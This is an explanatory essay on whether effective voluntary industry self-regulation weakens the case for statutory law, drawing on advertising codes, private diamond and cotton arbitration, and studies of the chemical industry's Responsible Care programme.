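# Does successful voluntary self-regulation weaken the case for mandatory regulation?

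## What does it mean for a voluntary regime to succeed, and why might that weaken the case for a law?

In industry self-regulation, the firms in a trade write and enforce rules for their own conduct. Advertisers, toy makers, chemical companies and film studios have all done this, and the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now do a version of it. A regime may take the form of a code, a pledge, a technical standard or a private tribunal, and it is voluntary if firms adopt it without a legal duty to do so. A statutory requirement is a duty imposed by legislation, or by a regulator acting under legislation, that carries a legal penalty for breach.

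When a voluntary regime seems to work, opponents of a law say it is no longer needed. Supporters say that firms have shown they can live with the rules, so codification (turning the content of the regime into a statutory requirement) would add little burden. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, a magazine digest of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, describes a similar split. Industry tends to favour voluntary programmes as the more practical kind of regulation, while some environmental advocates see them as an obstacle to stricter rules, and the two camps sometimes reach opposite verdicts on the same programme. Better data would settle part of this disagreement, but the rest depends on what "success" means and what a law is supposed to add.

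### From self-regulation to statute

Many kinds of rules lie between a firm's house rules and an Act of Parliament. In *Self-Regulation*, a survey of the law-and-economics literature, Ogus (1997) classifies them on two scales. The first is autonomy from government, which ranges from rules private to a firm or group to rules that need a minister's approval. The second is legal force, which ranges from standards that firms may ignore without penalty, through norms that a trade enforces by ostracism, to formally binding rules.

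British advertising has examples of each main type of regulation, and *Self-regulation and co-regulation*, from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), sets out who does what. Posters fall under self-regulation. The industry writes the code and pays for the system, and the ASA, an independent body that the industry founded, investigates complaints and rules on whether an ad must be changed or withdrawn. Television ads fall under co-regulation, in which industry writes or runs the rules and a public body approves, supervises or enforces them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, policed broadcast ads itself until November 2004, when it contracted the daily work to the ASA. It still holds legal responsibility and approves major changes to the broadcast code. An advertiser who misleads consumers breaks a statute, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

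These layers overlap, and the authorities usually let the ASA deal with a misleading ad under its own code before anyone goes to court. The ASA also says that the industry added its own layer of rules partly "to make further laws unnecessary". Using voluntary restraint to prevent a law is called forestalling.

Most "voluntary" regimes involve government more than the word suggests. The Australian Government's (2021) guide to regulatory impact analysis has a separate category, quasi-regulation, for industry–government agreements, accreditation schemes, and codes that industry develops with government involvement. If a co-regulatory scheme works, its success is poor evidence that the industry could do without a statute, because the scheme already relies on one.

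### The argument, with numbers

The argument against the law is that a law is justified by the harm it removes, less its costs, and harm that something else is already removing does not count in its favour. A working voluntary regime removes harm, which leaves less for the law to remove and so weakens the case for it.

Governments already use this reasoning in their written guidance. Under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), US agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of a rule against the alternatives, including not regulating, and choose the option with the greatest net benefit unless a statute requires otherwise. The Australian Government requires officials to compare at least three options, including a non-regulatory one, with the status quo as the benchmark. If a good voluntary code is already in force, it is part of the status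 quo, so a proposed law has to improve on it.

An invented example makes the steps concrete. Suppose an activity does 100 units of harm a year when there are no rules. A law would cut the harm to 10 and cost 15 to run, in the same units. Before any voluntary regime exists, the law is worth

100 − 10 − 15 = 75.

Then the firms adopt a code and harm falls to 20. That 20 is the residual harm, the harm that remains once the voluntary regime has had its effect. The same law is now worth

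20 − 10 − 15 = −5.

The law is as good as it ever was, and yet passing it has become a mistake.

The law's value falls by exactly the amount of harm the code removes, here 80 units, so on these assumptions success always weakens the case for a law. But the law is still worth passing if the harm remaining under the code exceeds 25 units, the sum of what the law would leave and what it would cost. Most people would consider a code that removed 70 of the 100 units a great success, yet the law would still be worth 5 units.

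The example also holds the cost of the law at 15 throughout, which is where the supporters' inference comes in. If firms have already trained the staff and bought the equipment, the law may add less than it would have done from a standing start. At a cost of 8 it is worth 20 − 10 − 8 = 2, and passing it is right after all. (The code has running costs of its own, too. If the law would replace the code, the saving belongs on the law's side.)

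So the opponents' argument is valid, but it depends on the figure of 20 being accurate for the whole activity and for as long as the legislature plans not to legislate.

### Four tests of success

*Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer-protection schemes by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists four things that a scheme's benefits depend on: how strong its commitments are, how much of the industry they cover, how well participants keep them, and what happens to those who don't. The list is sensible for someone designing a scheme, but someone deciding whether a scheme makes a law redundant needs to know what harm remains under it. The useful tests for that are adequacy, coverage, verification and durability.

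A voluntary regime is adequate if it reduces the risk enough. In 1995 the Federation of German Industries promised voluntary cuts in fuel consumption of up to 20 percent below 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 its members had met most of the commitments. Resources reports that researchers then looked at cement, the only industry with enough historical data for a comparison, and found that fuel efficiency had improved each year at about the same rate as over the previous two decades. The promise therefore changed little or nothing, even though the firms kept it.

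Coverage is the share of the relevant firms, or of the risk, that the regime reaches. From 1985 the US Direct Marketing Association ran a free list for people who did not want telemarketing calls. Only the association's members had to respect the list, and the association could punish only members. The government judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties, according to the OECD. A firm that stays outside a regime, or leaves it, is a holdout, and a few holdouts can be enough to reverse the answer. Suppose signatories produce 90 of the 100 units of harm and cut that by four-fifths, to 18, while holdouts still produce the other 10. Residual harm is then 28 and the law is worth 3. A count of signatories can therefore mislead, because the risk may come from the firms that did not sign.

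Verification means that outsiders can check the industry's claims. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey of their customers the following year found that the lenders were not fully complying. Without such a check, a legislature has only the industry's figure for residual harm. In the example, if the industry reports 20 but the true figure is 30, the law's net benefit changes from −5 to 5. The OECD acknowledges that most of its own case studies had no independent evaluation.

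Even with public data, it may be unclear what a regime achieved. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked firms to halve releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 1995. Releases fell by well over half, and several studies credited the programme. A later study left out two chemicals that an international treaty already restricted, and found that taking part had led to higher emissions. One can measure this year's harm without knowing what kept it low, but predicting next year's harm requires knowing the cause.

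Durability is whether a commitment survives when keeping it becomes costly. Effects can also fade even if no one renounces the commitment. According to Resources, researchers found small differences between members of Climate Wise, an American energy-efficiency programme, and comparable non-members, but these became indistinguishable from zero after two years. In the invented example, suppose the code has a one-in-sixteen chance each year of collapsing, which would return harm to 100. Expected harm then rises to 25, and the law breaks even. Durability is also the hardest of the four to observe in advance, since a good record in easy years is weak evidence of how a regime will perform in hard ones, and firms that keep up a regime only because they expect a law otherwise may abandon it once they stop expecting one.

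Industries often report success as a compliance rate, but a high rate of compliance with a weak code does not by itself pass any of these tests. It does not show that the code is adequate, as the cement case illustrates. The rate usually describes only members, so it does not show how much of the industry the code covers. If the firms did the counting, nobody has verified the rate. Nor is it evidence of durability, because firms that gave up nothing to comply have not shown that they would keep complying under strain.

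The estimate of the law's benefit deserves the same suspicion. Legislators tend to assume that a statute will deliver its 10, but firms comply badly with some statutes.

### The usual claims for and against

Miller (1985), in *The FTC and Voluntary Standards*, written while he was chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the standard case for self-regulation. He argues that the people in a market know best whether it needs a rule and which rule would work, notice problems sooner than officials do, and can drop or replace a bad rule more easily. The market that needs the rules also pays for them, whereas taxpayers would otherwise pay part of the cost. Ogus adds that monitoring and enforcement tend to be cheaper where regulator and firm trust each other.

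The objections are about as old. Rules that need an industry's consent may be weak because reluctant firms have to accept the wording too. Free riders avoid the costs of following the code but still benefit from the absence of a law. Sanctions are also weak. According to a UK government account of the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), it cannot fine advertisers or take them to court, so it relies on publicity, asking for trading privileges to be withdrawn, vetting repeat offenders' ads in advance and referring cases to public bodies. Economists add that incumbents can use a code to shut out rivals. Miller himself cites a member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers who used his position to harm a competitor that had an innovative boiler safety device.

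Miller sees it as an advantage of private rules that nobody will follow one once it becomes unnecessary. But people can also stop following a rule when it becomes expensive, even if it is still necessary, so this feature can make private rules less durable.

Voluntary regimes in environmental policy hardly ever do as well as the one in the invented example. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* judges their environmental effectiveness "often questionable" and their economic efficiency generally low. Resources puts the effects of the programmes it covers at between zero and 28 percent, with the energy programmes mostly near 5 percent. A code that removes 5 of 100 units leaves the law worth 70. Greenhouse gas emissions may be an unusually hard case, since cutting them often means using less energy, which firms already have a reason to do. Still, anyone who argues that a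 voluntary regime's success weakens the case for a law should first show that the regime has succeeded.

The case for a law also depends on how much harm would follow if the voluntary code failed. A government taskforce concluded, in the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, that self-regulation works best where the problem is clearly defined and there is no high risk of serious or widespread harm. The official handbook quoted in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form* similarly tells officials to consider direct regulation where a problem is high-risk or of high impact. The greater the potential harm, the smaller the chance of collapse needed to justify a law. If the code's collapse would cause 1,000 units of harm rather than 100, a yearly chance of about one in 200 is enough, provided that the law would have prevented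 the collapse.

### Whether success does reduce support, and whether it should

The discussion so far is about whether a voluntary regime's success should count against a law. Whether success actually reduces support for a law among voters, legislators or regulators is an empirical question, and the two answers can differ.

The economists Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, use a formal model to examine separately when self-regulation leaves society better off than government regulation and which of the two a government will choose. In the model, producers can adjust rules more cheaply than officials can, but letting them do so strengthens their bargaining position with the government. The government weighs the interests of consumers and producers by their political influence, so its choice may not be the best one for society. Consumers get almost no weight under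 a government captured by producers and nearly all of it under a populist one. As examples of mistaken choices, Grajzl and Murrell cite too much government regulation in the post-communist transition economies and too much self-regulation in American farm-commodity programmes after the New Deal. Their model covers self-regulation that fills in the details of a statute and deliberately excludes self-regulation meant to forestall a law, so it bears more on co-regulation than on a code that replaces a law.

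A regulator can also try to address the two questions together by checking results before it decides. Ofcom must by law consider the desirability of promoting effective self-regulation. Its memorandum with the ASA records that it assessed a decade of the broadcast arrangement against set criteria, consulted the public, and kept the arrangement.

In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large mobile-phone bill. The wireless industry's association revised its code so that customers would get free usage alerts. In response, the commission put its rule on hold but reserved the right to act if companies did not comply. The OECD notes that the commission's website tracked companies' compliance with the code. Whether the code justified putting the rule on hold, however, depends on how many customers still got such bills and how many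 of them a rule would have spared.

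## When has voluntary arbitration worked without compulsion?

Most of the voluntary environmental programmes described above achieved little, but private arbitration between merchants has a much better record. In a few trades, merchants have run their own tribunals for generations. They pay what the tribunals award and almost never go to court. If successful self-regulation makes law redundant anywhere, it should do so in these trades. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied two of them, diamonds and cotton, using their rulebooks, case records and interviews with traders.

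### The diamond club

Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, then the largest diamond-trading club (or "bourse") in the United States. It had 2,000 members and, in most years, a waiting list. Applicants needed at least two years in the industry. The club posted their photographs for ten days so members could object, and kept new members on probation for two years. Applicants also had to sign an agreement to take any diamond dispute with another member to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court could be fined or expelled, and the court would refuse to hear the case because the agreement was binding.

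Members brought about 150 disputes a year. The club first made both sides try to settle, and only thirty to forty cases went to judgment. The arbitrators were dealers whom the members had elected for two-year terms. They relied on trade custom, common sense, some Jewish law and, last, common-law principles. They had to rule within ten days of the hearing but did not have to give reasons. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it and apologised. The arbitrators still ordered him to make a full public apology and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

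If the loser did not comply within ten working days, the club posted the decision and his picture in the clubroom and informed the other bourses in a world federation of twenty. Each bourse had agreed to enforce the others' judgments, so a defaulter could not escape a judgment by moving his business to another city. The arbitrators could also suspend or expel him. They preferred suspension, because an expelled dealer has nothing left to lose and may sue the club. If the loser paid promptly, the club officially kept both the dispute and the award secret.

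Dealers valued the tribunal for its speed. A New York court could take up to three years to reach judgment, and a dealer with most of his capital tied up in one unpaid debt might have to stop trading in the meantime. Courts were also reluctant to compensate him for the deals he missed. Dealers did not think the tribunal was especially good at deciding hard cases. Many complained that the arbitrators were unpredictable and tended to split the difference, and gave this as a reason to settle.

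### Cotton

Cotton merchants have kept a private system going for much longer. Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, traces it to the mid-1800s and notes that it survived years of extreme price swings and large changes in the surrounding law. Surviving the price swings is good evidence of durability, because merchants have most to gain from breaking a contract when prices move sharply.

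The Memphis Cotton Exchange had ninety member firms, which typically handled about 75 percent of the US cotton trade. Its tribunal of seven arbitrators heard witnesses and mainly dealt with disputes between merchants. Cases decided between 1978 and 1991 took 39 days on average. A separate Board of Appeals handled disputes between merchants and textile mills. It worked entirely from documents, with the parties' names blacked out. The merchants' association appointed one arbitrator and the mills' association the other. The two arbitrators could call a third if they disagreed, but they never needed to in 28 cases between 1975 and 1996.

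Cotton arbitrators applied the written rules strictly, even when they disliked the result. In 1985, a Memphis panel imposed a penalty but recorded that it felt the penalty was unjust. The rules also tended to undercompensate winners, who received the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus small fixed penalties, but nothing for knock-on losses. The system produced quick, cheap and predictable decisions that people obeyed, but it did not always deliver full justice.

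A merchant who ignored an award risked expulsion, which the associations publicised widely. The Memphis exchange could also auction his membership and pay the winner of the arbitration from the proceeds, although by 1997 a membership was worth only about $2,500, down from about $20,000 at one time. The mills' association did not expel mills for defaulting, but there were few mills, and merchants and bankers soon heard which had not paid. Merchants typically refused to sell to a defaulting mill, or wanted a higher price or cash before delivery. Bernstein concludes that merchants and mills usually complied unless they were bankrupt or in severe financial distress.

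### When honesty pays

A simple model of repeated dealing explains both the compliance and the exception. Suppose a trader can gain G once by cheating. His good standing in the trade is worth V a year to him, starting next year, and cheating would cost him that standing for good. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight he puts on next year relative to this one. Next year's V is then worth dV to him today, the following year's is worth d²V, and so on. The whole series adds up to V × d/(1 − d), so honesty pays if

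G ≤ V × d/(1 − d).

Suppose a trader can gain 50 by cheating, while good standing brings him 10 a year. If the discount factor d is 0.9, good standing is worth 90 and he keeps his word. If d is 0.8, it is worth 40 and he cheats. The break-even point is about 0.83. In work on diamonds, Bernstein calls what the trader stands to lose a "reputation bond". It equals the present value of the profit on future deals that he would lose by a breach, less whatever he could replace elsewhere.

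The weight a trader puts on next year, d, depends partly on whether they expect to be in business by then. A trader who discounts the future by 5 percent a year and is certain to survive has a d of 0.95. If the same trader has a yearly chance of failure of just over 12 percent, d drops to the break-even point. A firm close to bankruptcy has a d well below that, which is why distressed firms are the ones that ignore awards.

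Both trades found a partial remedy, which gave a failing trader who hoped to return something to lose. To resume business, a bankrupt cotton merchant in practice had to rejoin an association, and its members were unlikely to readmit him until he had arranged to repay his fellow traders in full. The diamond club likewise required provision for all of a member's debts.

The condition also assumes that cheating is detected. If it is detected only half the time, the expected loss at a d of 0.9 falls from 90 to 45, and cheating for a gain of 50 becomes worthwhile. Diamond dealers did not rely on reputation where cheating was hard to detect. For example, a broker could receive an offer of $500 a carat, report $400 to the seller and keep the difference without either side easily finding out. To prevent this, the buyer sealed the stone in an envelope marked with the terms of his offer and signed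 across the seal.

### The law merchant

In a large market, traders may not know who has cheated whom. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model how private judges could solve this problem. They had in mind the "law merchant", the commercial rules that medieval merchants are supposed to have developed for themselves, and in particular the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

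In the model, two honest traders each earn 1 from a deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Traders change partners often, so a victim may never meet the cheat again. If everybody knows everybody's record, however, the cheat's next partner can punish him by cheating him in turn. He has to deal honestly in that round and take the loss, after which he returns to good standing. Traders have no reason to depart from this arrangement if

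d ≥ (α − 1)/(1 + β) and d ≥ β/(1 + β).

The inequality containing α deters the original offence. Cheating brings an extra α − 1 now, and next time the trader loses β when he could have earned 1. The inequality containing only β makes the offender accept his punishment, because he must prefer losing β now to dodging the loss and facing punishment again in the next round. If α and β are both 2, a d of one-third is enough to deter cheating, but it takes a d of two-thirds to make a cheat accept his punishment. On those numbers it is harder to get a loser to pay than to keep an honest trader honest. (Punishment here lasts one round, whereas the simpler condition above assumes that the cheat never recovers his standing.)

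In a big community it would cost too much for everyone to follow everyone else's record, so Milgrom and colleagues add a judge to their model. A trader asks the judge about a prospective partner before dealing, and only traders who ask may bring a dispute to the judge later. This makes it in traders' own interest to check on partners, and their fees pay for the judge. A trader who cheats and then refuses to pay the judgment loses future business, since the next person to ask will hear about it, so the judge needs good records but no police. The system works as long as inquiries, evidence and hearings cost little relative to how often people trade and how much they earn from it. The diamond club's noticeboard did much the same job as the model's judge.

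The logic is sound, but the Champagne fairs are a poor example of it. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the historical evidence and found that public authorities enforced the contracts. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use courts run by towns and the church, and this competition gave each court a reason to judge fairly. The government even used exclusion from the fairs, the type of sanction that accounts of private enforcement rely on. When Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation.

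Kadens, a law professor at Northwestern University, calls the whole law-merchant story a myth and says local governments helped protect traders' legal rights. The model still shows that reputation could enforce a private judgment under certain conditions, but it isn't evidence that Europe's largest medieval market operated without public courts.

### What the law supplied

The diamond and cotton systems have a better claim to have worked without compulsion. No statute required anyone to join, but the commercial pressure to do so was considerable. Members of the New York club handled about 80 percent of the rough diamonds entering the United States, and cotton merchants had to belong to a shippers' association to trade internationally. A merchant who stayed out of either system mostly hurt himself, whereas a telemarketer who stayed out of the industry's do-not-call list could keep phoning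 people who had asked not to be called.

Courts mattered in both trades. They held the diamond dealers to their promise to arbitrate. They also reviewed how arbitrations were conducted, but not the substance of the awards. A New York court set aside one award because of private communications with an arbitrator. In another case, a letter accusing the plaintiff of sympathy with the Palestine Liberation Organization had surfaced in the club, and the court sent the dispute to an independent arbitrator because the club might appear biased.

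A winner in either trade could also ask a court to turn the award into a judgment, but Bernstein reports that winners rarely needed to. In the diamond club, going to court would have exposed a dispute the loser wanted to keep quiet, and the bylaws added 15 percent to his bill for the winner's legal expenses.

Courts may matter even when they are rarely used, because a loser may pay knowing that a judge would make him. Nobody has observed these modern tribunals without courts behind them. The best evidence that reputation is a large part of why merchants pay comes from the bankrupt cotton merchants. A court had released them from their debts, so no judge would have made them pay. Yet Bernstein's interviewees described some who failed to win readmission to their association, then repaid their old creditors in full and were readmitted.

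Government supplied some services too. From 1972 the cotton industry had the US Department of Agriculture in Memphis carry out its quality arbitrations. The diamond club could decline claims involving complicated statutory rights. In one case it agreed to decide who owned consigned goods but declined the related trademark dispute. The law also limited the traders' main sanction, the refusal to deal. After an antitrust suit in 1951 over its boycott of Germans, the club added a bylaw warning members against conduct that could count as restraint of trade.

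Merchants entered these systems freely and seldom needed a court order, but the law would hold them to their agreement. The systems' success is a strong argument against replacing the cotton trade's contract rules with compulsory ones, because a new statute would have little harm left to remove and might well make disputes slower and more expensive. But it gives little reason to do without arbitration law, which was part of the arrangement that succeeded.

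The success may also depend on the trade staying fairly closed. By 1992 younger diamond dealers, who tended to know their trading partners less well, often put key terms in writing, and enforceable written contracts were gradually coming into use. In cotton, textile production in developing countries grew faster than respect for trade rules and arbitration awards, according to *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade*, an article in the trade magazine Cotton Grower. The article also mentions the worst economic period in 25 years, so globalisation may not be the only cause. Either cause would fit the condition for honest dealing, since newcomers may have less reputation to lose and a slump makes next year's business less certain for everyone.

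### People who never joined

In all these cases, one trader harms another. The victim of a broken cotton contract chose to sign it, usually knew which tribunal would hear a dispute, and can refuse to deal with the offender again. People outside the trade may have none of these protections.

The repeated-dealing condition depends on the gain from cheating and the value of good standing, but not on the size of the harm. This hardly matters in a closed trade, because the people harmed can withdraw their business. But suppose a member saves 50 by taking a shortcut that does 500 of harm to strangers. If the other members keep dealing with him, he loses no standing, so he gains from the shortcut however much he cares about the future, and he would gain just as much if the harm were 5,000.

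A private system can even move losses from members to outsiders. The cotton trade's Board of Appeals circulated its decisions without the parties' names. Bernstein points out that a decision might reveal that a firm was near collapse. Traders would learn the firm's name through gossip and could protect themselves, but railways, truckers and insurance companies would take longer to find out. The custom of repaying fellow traders in full after a bankruptcy also favored members, since other creditors could not press for repayment by withholding membership. Bernstein adds that diamond dealers' secrecy kept out competitors and helped to "ward off unwanted government regulation of the market".

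In a 1971 Memphis case, the parties admitted in writing that their transaction had directly violated the regulations governing it. The arbitrators declined to take part, and remarked that the parties would have been wise to settle "as quickly and as quietly as possible". That is reasonable advice from a body that resolves disputes between merchants, but it would be alarming from a regulator responsible for protecting the public.

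Outsiders could sometimes get a hearing. The diamond club usually agreed to hear a non-member's complaint if the member consented, and in 1995 the Memphis exchange set up a separate tribunal for non-members, hoping the public would see it as fair. But this helps people who have a dispute with an identifiable trader and can agree with him on a tribunal. It does not help someone who suffers from a risk shared by thousands, or who never finds out which firm caused the damage. Nor does it help when the parties to a dispute are content to let others bear the harm. If a railway and its union submit a wage claim to arbitration, the award can settle it, but passengers who would be stranded by a strike cannot make either side choose arbitration.

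Ogus suggests that private ordering may be appropriate where the people who create a risk can bargain at low cost with those exposed to it. His example is health and safety at work, since employers and workers already deal with each other, though he notes that some scholars have reservations even there. Customers may have some leverage without bargaining, because one bad supplier can damage the reputation of a whole trade. Ogus cites a prediction that self-regulation of quality will be viable where the industry body can monitor its members at low cost, there are few local markets and customers can easily switch suppliers. Somebody who lives downwind of a factory and buys nothing from it cannot put pressure on it by switching suppliers, so a code meant to protect outsiders needs some other source of pressure on the firms.

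## Which industry safety codes have protected outsiders?

In 1989 the American chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care, which promised better protection for the people living near its plants. US law requires plants to report their toxic releases and their worst accidents, so researchers could check whether the code worked. They found that it probably prevented some accidents but did not reduce pollution, and may have increased it.

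### A code without penalties

The industry was unpopular by then. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, did the most damage to its reputation. According to industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

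The industry's trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. These specified what firms should do but set no required level of safety or cleanliness. The pollution code committed firms to "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

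Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

Bad performers may join a code like this to hide among good ones (adverse selection), and members may sign up and then do very little (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, since the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Defenders of codes without penalties reply that executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, that a code can change what managers think is normal, and that regular meetings spread good practice.

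### Who joins, and why it matters

Comparisons of members with non-members suffer from selection bias because firms choose whether to join, and those that do may have been better or worse to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that non-member plants each emit 100 units and that plants that join would each have emitted 120 without the code. If the code cuts members' emissions to 110, it has worked, but members still emit more than non-members. If members would have emitted only 80 anyway, a code with no effect would appear to have cut emissions by 20 percent.

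King and Lenox found that the firms in the chemical industry's voluntary programme in 1990 tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. They also tended to operate in dirtier parts of the industry and to pollute more than other firms in the same sector. Such firms stood to gain most from other members' advice and from the cover that membership gave them.

King and Lenox dealt with this partly through how they measured performance. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and sector would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. Their outcome measure was how fast a firm's score improved, after allowing for how dirty the firm was at the start.

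Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 standard deviations a year, but statistically significant. King and Lenox then compared each firm's years in the programme with its years outside it, which removes any permanent difference between firms. Firms still improved more slowly while they were members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Only the few firms that joined or left after 1990 contribute to that comparison, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox are fairly confident that the code did not help and less sure that it did harm.

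Meanwhile, toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. One explanation is that the code helped by turning campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. Another is that members had counted their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

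### Pollution

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers a longer period, following 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It uses instrumental variables to account for firms choosing whether to join. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain the idea with the example of Dow Chemical in an earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, which allows a fairer comparison between members and non-members. They also used whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

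The published study found that members' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The earlier version, which measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase.

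The results in the earlier version also depend heavily on the method. A conventional regression put members' pollution per employee about 20 percent above that of similar plants, but correcting for selection shrank the gap to between 3 and 5 percent. In the raw data, members' average pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. An industry could honestly quote those figures, but members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty plants tend to improve faster anyway.

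The instruments are valid only if lessons from one plant do not make it cheaper to clean up another. If Dow's engineers took a method from New Jersey to Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would fall whether or not the code did anything. But that would tend to make membership look better than it was, so it is unlikely to explain a finding that members polluted more. The estimates differ on whether the code did harm, but none shows a worthwhile reduction in pollution. The code had therefore removed little or none of the harm that a pollution law in the 1990s would have addressed.

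Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tested a more optimistic theory, that some firms would do the work to keep the programme credible even if others free-rode. They found a significant reduction in pollution per employee at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

Joining an environmental programme could lead a plant to pollute more. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes firms look alike and reduces the pressure on the bad ones. Government inspectors may also have scrutinised members less. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. A code that leads to lighter oversight without better conduct can leave outsiders worse off than having no code.

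### Accidents

The code's record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3 percent reduction. They counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized three.

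Here too, a raw comparison would have been misleading. Slides on Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give a yearly rate of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. The study's instrument for membership was the share of a firm's toxic releases that were hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules required firms to cut those pollutants anyway, so a firm with a high share gave up little by also promising to pollute less, and was more likely to join. The share should not affect accidents directly, because the equipment that captures these pollutants has little to do with whether a worker falls or a pressure vessel bursts.

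The 69 percent figure still calls for caution. The main results are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the result for fatal accidents is not significant. The model also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the code, nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants. For the kinds of accidents most closely related to the code, it implies a rate of 6.70. Those accidents are a subset of the total, so the two estimates cannot both be right.

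Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, matching member plants with non-members that looked equally likely to join. By this method, members had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants than they would have had otherwise, a reduction of about 29 percent. Matching cannot correct for differences that are missing from the data, but this smaller figure seems the safer one to use. They estimate that even this reduction saves $180 million a year.

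One explanation for the contrast with pollution is that the two improvements differ in cost and financial return. An accident destroys equipment and can raise a firm's liability and insurance costs. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying closer attention to safety, without buying much new equipment, and workers have good reason to cooperate. The programme directed managers' attention to safety by making chief executives sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting toxic releases often means redesigning a process or buying treatment equipment. Many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a firm might recover none of that expense.

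Concern for reputation probably had the same effect, since explosions make the news and routine emissions seldom do. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that a chemical firm's accident harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank after the industry formed a new self-regulatory body. Firms therefore shared an interest in preventing accidents, but also in persuading people to worry less. King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by influencing public perception without addressing the problem.

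The accident result is also weaker evidence about outsiders than it first appears, because the figures come from workplace-safety records. Fewer fires and leaks should make the neighbours safer too, but the clearest gains went to people on site. Pollution is a better test of whether the code protected people with no connection to the firm, and the code failed that test.

### What certification changed

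Critics had long blamed Responsible Care's reliance on self-assessment. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with outside verification. It also cited praise for Responsible Care at that year's Johannesburg summit on sustainable development. From 2005 every member had to hire independent auditors to certify its headquarters and a sample of its plants, with the first round due by the end of 2007.

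Two studies tested whether certification helped by comparing the change at members' plants after it began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without certification.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. Both studies measure only what certification added, so they don't show that the programme as a whole did nothing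 for accidents.

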